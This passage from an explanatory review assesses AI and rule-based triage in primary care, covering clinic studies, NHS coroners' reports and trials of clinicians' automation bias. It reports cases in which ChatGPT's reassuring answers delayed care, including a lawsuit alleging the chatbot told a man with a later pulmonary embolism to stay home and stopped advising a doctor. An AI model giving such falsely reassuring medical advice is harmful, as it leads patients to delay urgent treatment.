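About two thirds of the software's net lead came from urinary complaints, which made up only a fifth of the visits. The raters scored the software higher in 40.8% of those visits and the physician higher in 9.2%. Physicians often failed to order a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections, for example, and software can follow such a guideline very reliably. The lead was much smaller for respiratory complaints, where the raters scored the software higher in 15.9% of visits and the physician higher in 11.7%.

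The harm figures correspond to about 13 visits for the software and 21 for the physicians. In about 8 of the 13, the physician's decision was also potentially harmful. The weighting makes this number uncertain, but it suggests that physicians may miss most of the software's potentially harmful mistakes. The physicians may have followed bad advice, or the same incomplete history may have misled both them and the software. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody recorded whether the physicians had read the advice.

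The paper gives little direct evidence for its conclusion that the software was better than physicians at identifying critical red flags. The raters gave reasons for 111 visits in which either the software or the physician did better and at least one of them did badly. They blamed the physician for overlooking a red flag or risk factor in about five of these visits and the software in three or four. The evidence is stronger on referrals for an in-person examination, which physicians wrongly omitted in about 17 visits and the software in about 7. In one visit, the software overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and had trouble breathing when lying down. Cough was one of the accepted symptoms, so limiting the software to certain complaints did not exclude this patient's more dangerous illness.

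Physicians did better when patients gave different answers in the video visit than in the interview, for example about breathlessness. Joan answered "no" to the breathlessness question in her app, but a physician who saw her pause for breath might have asked again.

### Objections to the Cedars-Sinai study

The raters knew which advice came from the software, because its format was too different from the physicians' to disguise. K Health funded the study, and its employees extracted the data and took part in the rating process. The ratings were also partly subjective. The first two raters disagreed widely enough to need a third in 114 of the 199 visits where the software and physician differed. The team had no follow-up data, so it could not tell whether the higher-rated advice would have led to better health.

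Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They report that the researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai interpreted the results independently of the company. They also say that physicians had to scroll down to see the software's advice and may often not have seen it. They therefore consider the results a conservative estimate of how much the software could improve care.

That is reasonable if physicians would accept the good advice and reject the bad. The study did not test whether they would, and other research on clinicians' reliance on AI gives reasons to doubt it. The comparison also favours the physicians in one respect, because they had spoken to the patient, while the software had only the interview and the medical record.

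### Sorting coughs in Reykjavik

In *Triaging Patients With Artificial Intelligence for Respiratory Symptoms in Primary Care*, Ellertsson and colleagues (2023) describe a model that covers only respiratory symptoms and sorts patients by risk instead of diagnosing them. They trained it on 1,500 clinical notes from primary-care clinics in the Reykjavik area. Each patient had one of seven diagnosis codes, which covered colds, influenza, bacterial pneumonia, acute bronchitis, asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The model used only information that a patient could give before a visit.

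The team then had the model sort other patients into ten risk groups and looked up what had happened to them. Patients in the five lower groups were younger, had less inflammation in their blood tests and came back less often. None of their chest X-rays showed pneumonia. The team concluded that doctors could stop ordering X-rays for these groups. *AI and Primary Care*, a scoping review, describes what appears to be the same model and reports a 25% reduction in X-ray referrals.

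Checking outcomes by risk group is a better test of triage than checking diagnoses, because a model can put a patient in the right group without identifying the condition. But the training notes came only from patients whose final diagnosis was one of the seven codes, so they would not have included a patient like Joan, who had a clot in the lung. The notes were also written by doctors, who had already decided which symptoms to ask about and record.

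*AI and Primary Care* also describes a system that correctly flagged 98% of the consultations suitable for remote care but identified the patient's specific reason for the consultation in only 48%. Another triage tool in the review did much better with non-urgent cases (74%) than with urgent ones (42%), although urgent cases matter more when a tool decides who can wait.

### AMIE with 98 patients

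Both K Health studies and the Icelandic one used old records. Brodeur and colleagues instead followed new patients who chatted with AMIE, Google's conversational system, up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. *The Lancet* has since published the study, which Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

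The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Of the patients, 140 agreed to take part, 114 started a chat, 100 finished one, and 98 also went to their appointment. During the chat, two of the 114 turned out to have concerns the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Staff had screened both patients beforehand, but the complaint in the clinic's records was not the one they really wanted to discuss. Two patients are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that out-of-scope patients can get through human screening even when the exclusions are easy to state.

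The physician supervising each chat could stop it because of a risk of harm to someone, serious distress, potential clinical harm from the conversation, or a request from the patient. No physician stopped any of the 100 chats, but with a sample that size, the true rate of stopped chats could still be as high as 3%.

The preprint describes three occasions when supervisors stepped in without stopping the chat. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. Two of the three occasions in the preprint concerned emergencies, so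 the absence of safety stops doesn't mean that AMIE could have managed alone.

Brodeur and colleagues state that AMIE's ability to handle patients who need emergency care remains unstudied in practice, because clinic staff had already excluded them. The study also included few patients with uncommon conditions. The team sorted diagnoses into standard categories and compared the study's patients with everyone who had an urgent visit in the same period.

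| Category | Study patients | All urgent visits |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or complex conditions | 8.2% | 20.5% |
| Metabolic and hormonal conditions | 0% | 6.4% |
| Low back and neck pain | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| Skin problems | 13.3% | 7.3% |

AMIE's list of likely diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. Reviewers who did not know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patient, and many had also read AMIE's transcript. AMIE would probably have been less accurate if the cases had included the clinic's usual share of rare and complex conditions.

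The probability AMIE assigned to its first diagnosis rose during the conversation whether or not that diagnosis was correct. Its uncertainty at the end did not differ significantly between the conversations that succeeded and those that failed. A rule that escalated low-confidence cases would therefore have done little to find the 43 patients whose first diagnosis was wrong.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats improved or worsened anyone's care. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for it. The patients knew that a physician was watching, and they needed a laptop or desktop computer, which may have kept some older people out. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors reported having had no chance to read the chat transcript or summary before the appointment.

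### Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. At every visit, a clinical officer with a three-year diploma in medicine examines the patient and writes notes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, then comments on the diagnosis and treatment. The model is not limited to a fixed list of conditions.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. They found a safety concern in 37% of the officers' first notes. They also judged the model's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable medicine or left out an important possible diagnosis. The officers fully or partly adopted that advice in 67 of the 115 visits. Follow-up found that none of the potentially harmful advice had injured a patient.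 In 118 visits, the model's advice reduced or removed a risk in the officer's notes.

Some of the errors came from a lack of local knowledge. The model read "FGC", which the officers used for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A developer who moves a narrow model to another country could have this problem even if the list of conditions stays the same.

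Penda then tested a newer version in a randomised trial, the strongest design among these studies. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the model. They measured treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

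Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for the uneven spread of patients across clinics and officers, the team estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. The uncertainty ranges from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. A large effect in either direction is unlikely, since the team's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

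Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits judged that the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans did improve. This is a reason for caution about the Cedars-Sinai study, which also relied on physicians' ratings and had no outcome data. Better-rated decisions may take longer than 14 days to affect patients' health, or most primary-care patients may recover whatever the clinician does.

The trial can't establish whether the model affects rare harms. Fourteen patients seen with the model and 17 seen without it died or were admitted to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They also excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. The model had an easier task than a triage app, because an officer had examined each patient and chosen what to write down before the model gave advice.

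### How much of this is routine general practice

Alamoudi and colleagues concluded that no published evaluation had used real patient data from routine general practice. Taken literally, this is too broad, since the Icelandic notes came from ordinary clinics, but it is nearly true of systems that decide from a patient's own account who needs a clinician. The patients in the more than 100,000 K Health visits had chosen a virtual clinic, the Boston patients had already been through triage, and the Kenyan model used clinicians' notes.

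The studies also excluded many of the patients on whom a narrow system is most likely to fail. K Health's first study left out visits without a clear diagnosis, and its second left out those of uncertain urgency. The Boston and Kenyan studies left out emergencies. Each exclusion makes sense on its own, but together they leave the limits of what such a system covers almost untested. A better study would include everyone who contacts an ordinary practice, record what the system would have done, and follow each patient until the diagnosis was clear. To keep patients safe, the practice's usual triage would still decide their care.

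### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has limited an AI system to one task rather than to a set of diseases. In January 2026, the state began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common medicines that a clinician had already prescribed. It excluded pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. The software passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

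This largely avoids the basic objection to narrow triage models, because a patient who wants a prescription renewed can read the medicine's name on the box.

Under the launch rules, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicines before the software acts alone in that class. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. Doctronic also reported that its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is weak evidence about renewals, which depend more on noticing that an old treatment no longer suits the patient than on choosing a treatment.

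The American Medical Association objected that AI used without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients. Renewing a prescription gives a doctor a chance to notice that something has changed. For example, a woman who takes an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure should stop if she becomes pregnant, because the drug can harm the fetus. Her medicine could be on the approved list and her prescription in order, so the software would have to ask about pregnancy to detect that she needs a doctor.

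## Incident reports and studies of the handover to clinicians

Most of the clinic studies ended at or soon after the system's recommendation, so they contain little information about what happens after a case is handed over. Coroners in England and Wales sometimes reconstruct those events in detail. When an inquest uncovers a risk that could kill other people, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to those who could reduce the risk. Several of these reports concern NHS 111, the non-emergency line and website, and 999, the emergency number. The triage software in these cases follows rules written by people.

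### Three deaths after rule-based triage

Chloe Ellis had the same condition as Joan, the invented patient with a clot in her lung. On 31 August 2024 she used NHS 111 online to report chest pain, back pain and breathlessness, and she entered that she took a contraceptive pill, which can raise the risk of clots. The software's rules flagged a suspected pulmonary embolism, and it advised her to go to an emergency department. In *Chloe Ellis*, the coroner, Longstaff (2025), found that the website never told her about the suspected embolism. Staff at the hospital could not see her online answers and did not ask about her medicines. They diagnosed a viral illness and sent her home, where she collapsed three days later and died the same day. Longstaff concluded that Ellis would probably have lived if the hospital had known about the pill, because doctors would then have tested her for a clot and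 treated it.

Muluembet Yohanes, who was 53, had a rare condition, a giant tumour of the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. Surgeons removed it on 24 January 2025, and the hospital told her to get medical help immediately if she vomited more than once. A week later her son rang 111 and said that she had had brain surgery and had been vomiting for 48 hours. According to the coroner, the software had no category for neurosurgery, so the call handler recorded a head injury (Lee, 2026, *Muluembet Yohanes*). This mistake gave the call a higher priority than a correct entry would have, and a clinician rang back within an hour.

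The clinician learned about the pituitary operation but advised her to stay at home, keep drinking and eat small amounts. The next morning she had a cardiac arrest, probably after a seizure. Her sodium level was critically low, which is a known complication of the operation. She died in hospital later that month. Lee could not say whether earlier treatment would have saved her.

In this case the system escalated an unusual case and a clinician dealt with it on time, but nobody asked whether the hospital had given the patient any warnings. Lee was concerned that the software has no question about this. NHS England (2026) replied that it could not add a question for every possible operation or condition, because the software works from symptoms. The patient's operation was exactly seven days before the first call. Some question sets include one about surgery in the last seven days, but a call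 can reach an outcome before that question comes up.

NHS England is right that no list of questions could include every operation, but a general question, such as "Did the hospital tell you what to watch for?", would apply to most patients who have just left hospital. The software would not need any information about the pituitary gland to ask it. NHS England says call handlers already have a separate route for patients with such instructions, and that it is reviewing how it trains them to use that route.

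On 22 July 2024, the parents of 17-year-old Oliver Shelley rang 999 because he was vomiting, was less conscious than normal and had a rash that did not fade under pressure. They told the adviser that they feared meningitis. *Oliver Shelley* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the adviser could not decide which of the listed symptoms to put first and asked for support to find out whether the software had a pathway for meningitis. The call ended after an hour with the promise of a callback within 20 minutes. The callback came after 1 hour and 41 minutes, long after his parents had taken him to hospital. He died that night of meningococcal septicaemia, a bacterial infection of the blood.

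The ambulance service accepted that the adviser had not followed the correct procedure. Henderson also notes that advisers found it hard to triage possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients with several symptoms. She does not say that a faster response would have saved him.

Other coroners have criticised the content of the rules. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Hannah Royle Prevention of future deaths report* (2021), the coroner found that the questions about abdominal pain did not distinguish well enough between its many possible causes and symptoms. After the death of Esma Guzel, a coroner objected that the 111 rules did not assess in detail how worried the parents were or allow for a GP having already seen the patient, according to NHS Digital (2022). Parents' worry and an earlier GP visit can both suggest that a common symptom has an uncommon cause.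 The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2026) concerns a three-year-old who died of sepsis. The inquest heard that NHS Pathways and another telephone triage system were likely to lead to different ambulance responses for breathing problems.

### Two cases involving ChatGPT

Learned models have a much shorter record, and the best-documented cases involve general chatbots that patients used on their own. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had spells of double vision after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. His specialist thought they were harmless but told him to see a GP or go to the emergency room if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure. He already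 suspected a stroke and hoped the answer would save him the trip.

A man asked ChatGPT whether his symptoms were possible. It answered that they were possible and usually temporary, and that he should tell his doctor. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, until a third episode, and then called an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, and he recovered fully. When Saenger and colleagues asked the chatbot directly whether such symptoms could be a stroke, it advised against delaying medical care. ChatGPT had correctly answered the man's question, but a triage system would need to work out that he was really asking whether he could safely stay at home.

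A Florida pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice from GPT-4o, a model the company has since retired. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), he alleges that the chatbot told him to stay at home and limit his movement because of dizzy spells. He says that when he then asked about tenderness in his groin, it replied that this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he went into hospital with a pulmonary embolism. He also claims that the chatbot advised him to consult a doctor in its early answers but stopped doing so in later ones. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the allegations.

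### Why the reports give no failure rate

Coroners have linked 11 deaths to safety concerns about NHS Pathways in reports dating from 2015 onwards, according to Healthcare IT News' *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls*. The software now supports more than 2.5 million assessments a month. These figures do not give a useful failure rate, because coroners investigate only deaths and write such reports only if they think the danger remains. Some of these patients might have died even with perfect triage.

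Counts of less serious harm are probably less reliable. *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body on the online forms patients use to contact their GP, found few recorded incidents. But staff at the practices investigators visited gave examples of harm or near-harm and acknowledged that they did not always report them. Case reports are therefore useful for finding out how handovers fail, but not for estimating how often they do.

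### Patients who don't act on the advice

An escalation may require the patient to act, for example by travelling to hospital. The man with double vision did not follow the correct instruction his specialist had given him. Muluembet Yohanes's son rang 111 again on the morning of her cardiac arrest, but the service did not assess her because he was not with her. It repeatedly told him that she "could" go to hospital, which is weak advice for someone with repeated vomiting after brain surgery.

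It is less clear how often patients disregard triage advice. In the British experiment with volunteers, many participants did not adopt correct suggestions, but they were not ill. *Can AI Help Improve Acute Care Operations?*, by Ding, Freeman and Hasija (2021), cites a study of the Buoy Health chatbot in which 32% of users lowered the level of care they intended to seek after using it. This saves visits but benefits patients only if the advice was right.

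Some patients can't use the tool. HSSIB found patients in different parts of England who believed they could no longer get care from their GP if they could not use the online form. A narrow system that escalates by showing another form would exclude these patients again.

### Messages that arrive without the reason for concern

Chloe Ellis followed the advice, but the hospital was not told that a clot was suspected. West Yorkshire Integrated Care Board (2025), which plans local NHS services, told the coroner that no emergency department in its area could access NHS 111 online assessments at the time. It expected a national data standard could make them available by March 2026, but the standard did not yet work with the hospital trust's computer system. The Greater Manchester Integrated Care Board's *FOI 2025/1524* (2025) confirms that the board has arranged this access for its emergency departments.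 Whether the doctor receives the reason for an escalation can therefore depend on where the patient lives.

Showing the patient the suspected diagnosis would have been a cheaper safeguard. If the website had displayed "possible blood clot in the lung" and "contraceptive pill", she could have repeated those words at the desk. Developers sometimes hide a suspected diagnosis to avoid frightening people or appearing to diagnose them, but here the patient was the only link between the two services.

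A handover can fail if staff do not read the information they are sent. In Nottinghamshire, a coroner found that ambulance staff did not reliably read the details from 111 before they cancelled an ambulance and referred the patient elsewhere, according to InquestIQ's *Adam Hussain*. Deka Chambers' *Coroner’s safety report sent to Secretary of State and Royal College* (2026) describes Mark Simpson, who had chest pain and whose urgent hospital referral became routine during triage. His GP notes did not record the content of a 111 call.

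In one case in the HSSIB report, a patient with a worrying skin problem mentioned a history of skin cancer in a first online request, and a GP made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate at that point. The problem got worse while the patient waited, but the second request did not repeat the history of cancer. Administrative staff assumed the patient was already under follow-up and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient needed complex surgery.

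NHS 111 online had a suspected disease to pass on, but a narrow model that escalates a case because it looks unfamiliar may have only "none of these". A clinician who receives that label with "cough, nine days" might reasonably think of bronchitis. The handover should therefore list the answers that made the case unusual and the questions the system never asked.

### When no clinician is free

Allan Hamilton emailed his GP practice on 14 November 2023 to report breathing difficulties. The practice replied three days later, asking whether he still needed an appointment. Two days after that, he was found dead at home, having died of pneumonia. Mutch (2024), in *Allan Hamilton*, concluded that he would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on the first day. The practice encouraged patients to make contact electronically but had no system for tracking emails like his and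 no clear way to triage them. No algorithm was involved, but a triage model that sent its escalations to the same inbox would have had the same result.

When demand is high, some practices limit how many online requests they accept in a day. HSSIB says they do this to protect patients' safety. The limit keeps the queue short enough for staff to read, but a patient who tries to send a request after the limit is reached might have an urgent problem, such as a blood clot.

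Ding and colleagues studied over-triage with a queueing model, a mathematical description of how people choose between services and how long they then wait. In the model, patients combine a triage tool's advice with their own judgement. If the tool recommends emergency care too often, its warnings carry little information, and emergency visits fall. Developers, by contrast, often treat over-triage as the safe error and worry mainly that it will fill emergency departments.

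In an invented example of how this can happen, 200 of 1,000 patients need an emergency department. Patients judge their own urgency correctly 80% of the time, and they go to the emergency department if they think there is at least a 20% chance that they need it. Without a tool, 320 patients go, 160 of them needlessly. The clinic then introduces an over-cautious tool that recommends emergency care for 95% of patients who need it and 60% of those who don't.

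| Patient's own view | Tool's advice | Emergencies | Other patients | Chance of an emergency | Patient's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 152 | 96 | 61% | Emergency department |
| Emergency | See a GP | 8 | 64 | 11% | GP |
| Mild | Emergency | 38 | 384 | 9% | GP |
| Mild | See a GP | 2 | 256 | 1% | GP |

If everyone followed the tool's advice, 670 people would go to the emergency department, but only 248 go, 72 fewer than without the tool. The tool advises emergency care so often that patients who feel only mildly ill ignore it. It rarely advises seeing a GP, but that advice is persuasive, so some worried patients decide not to go to the emergency department. The tool correctly warns 38 people who had not recognised that they had an emergency, but none of them go to the emergency department. With the tool, the number of people with an emergency who see a GP instead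 rises from 40 to 48.

Ding and colleagues also found that an informative and reasonably accurate tool can make the whole system perform worse. They trace this to the fees patients pay for each service and to how the tool trades missed emergencies against false alarms. People in queueing models usually consider their own wait and risk but not the delay they cause for others, so giving each patient better information does not guarantee shorter queues overall. The work is theoretical, and real patients may weigh advice less carefully than the model assumes. It is still a good reason to measure where patients go after using a tool, as well as what the tool recommended.

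### Too many alerts, and a second model as a filter

Needless escalations can also wear down the clinicians who receive them. Hospitals have long had this problem with automatic drug-safety warnings, many of which doctors override. In the earlier example of a clinic with 1,000 visits, the model could have handled two thirds of the 270 escalated cases, so a nurse would soon learn that most of them are harmless. The queueing model shows the same effect in patients.

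Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose putting a stronger model between the first model and the human reviewer. Cheap models would sort the messages, a mid-sized model would screen them for problems, and the strongest model would judge only the doubtful or risky cases. People would review the cases that remained unresolved or had very high stakes. They base the proposal on an argument about workload and cost, and do not report a trial.

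Suppose the stronger model in the 1,000-visit clinic correctly clears 120 of the 180 needless escalations and wrongly clears 9 of the 90 out-of-scope cases. Clinicians then review 141 cases instead of 270, but the stronger model's errors raise the number of out-of-scope cases that no clinician sees from 10 to 19. The shorter queue might be worth the added misses, particularly if it means that a nurse rings within the hour. To limit those misses, a developer could let the stronger model reorder the queue but not remove anyone with a red flag from it.

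### Clinicians who accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

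A triage model for common conditions would create similar circumstances, since it would correctly assess one cold after another before a patient like Joan came in. Its mistakes would also be much rarer than 12 in 40, which might make clinicians even less watchful.

Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference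 was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the suggestions.

Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. On the second attempt, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

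In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the citations supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. Doctors who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some doctors may have judged a citation supportive because the model's answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a handover note that reads "probable bronchitis" and links to a bronchitis guideline could be riskier than a note with no diagnosis.

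One remedy improved doctors' scores in a trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained doctors who could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, which averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Other models can probably detect deliberately inserted errors more easily than errors they would make too. The experiments on agreement between models showed that language models often share mistakes, and the traffic light would then be green for a wrong answer.

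These experiments measured harm from wrong advice, but on average AI advice still tends to help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone, so a developer can't assume that adding a clinician will remove the model's errors. None of these trials tested the handover from a primary-care triage system, where the clinician may also be able to examine the patient.

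### Withholding the AI's opinion on uncertain cases

To avoid misleading clinicians with wrong advice, a system could withhold its opinion when it is unsure, which is called selective prediction. The theory usually assumes that the clinician then decides as if the AI did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians, most of whom worked in hospital medicine. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which could occur together.

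The clinicians worked through three cases without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, and the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Patients without the condition who got treatment | Patients with the condition who got none |
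|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's predictions, including wrong ones | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions returned needless treatment to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment, which is the more dangerous error in triage. Clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. Every clinician in the group with withheld predictions had to confirm that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may still have read a missing prediction as a "no", or concentrated on the conditions for which they saw one.

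The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from the "no AI" row. The detector also performed better than a real one would, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones.

The clinician's miss rate in the earlier decision rule should be the rate after a deferral, not the rate in ordinary work. The two rates differed by 11 percentage points in this experiment, which would be enough to change the decision about many patients.

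Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the miss rate was only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the rest. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. Showing no output might work better than showing part of it. Jabbour and colleagues cite an experiment on wildlife conservation in which the AI's input was either complete or absent, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. The Cedars-Sinai software, which withholds almost everything in uncertain cases, is closer to that design.

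### Harder cases and less practice

A narrow model that works well changes clinicians' mix of patients. In the 1,000-visit example, out-of-scope cases made up 10% of all visits but 33% of those the system escalated. If an ordinary visit takes 10 minutes and an out-of-scope one takes 20, clinicians see 73% fewer patients but save only 67% of their time, because the average visit lengthens from 11 to 13 minutes. A clinic that cut its staff in proportion to the fall in visits would have too few clinicians.

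Cases may also feel harder than they are when an AI defers them. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians rated the difficulty of comparable cases at 1.17 without AI and 1.27 when the AI deferred, on a scale from 1 to 4. The difference is small, and the team did not test whether it could be due to chance. There seems to be no study of whether a narrow triage system tires clinicians or leads them to quit.

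Clinicians may also lose practice on common conditions. The best evidence for such an effect comes from a different field. Researchers at four Polish endoscopy centres reported in 2025 that doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22% of those done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed.

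Nobody appears to have measured whether family doctors or triage nurses get worse at recognising unusual cases when a model handles the common ones. The concern is plausible, because a doctor partly recognises an unusual cough by having seen hundreds of ordinary ones. A clinic could guard against this by sending clinicians a random sample of the cases the model would normally handle. The sample would also show how often the model misses an out-of-scope patient, which the clinic can't learn from the escalated cases alone.

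### Legal duties on scope and oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Other triage software can fall into the same class if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Makers of high-risk systems must state the intended purpose and known limits, and design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. They must also enable the people overseeing it to stay aware of automation bias, though the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone offers limited protection. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices.

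American and British device rules depend mainly on the maker's claimed use for a product. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but only if it is for health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. A major change to a cleared device's intended use requires a new clearance, so extending a narrow system to cover pregnant women or chest pain could require one.

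In Great Britain, regulators judge the intended purpose of triage software from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. Since 16 June 2025, stricter rules have also required makers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. These duties don't include ensuring that a hospital can open the triage assessment when the patient arrives.
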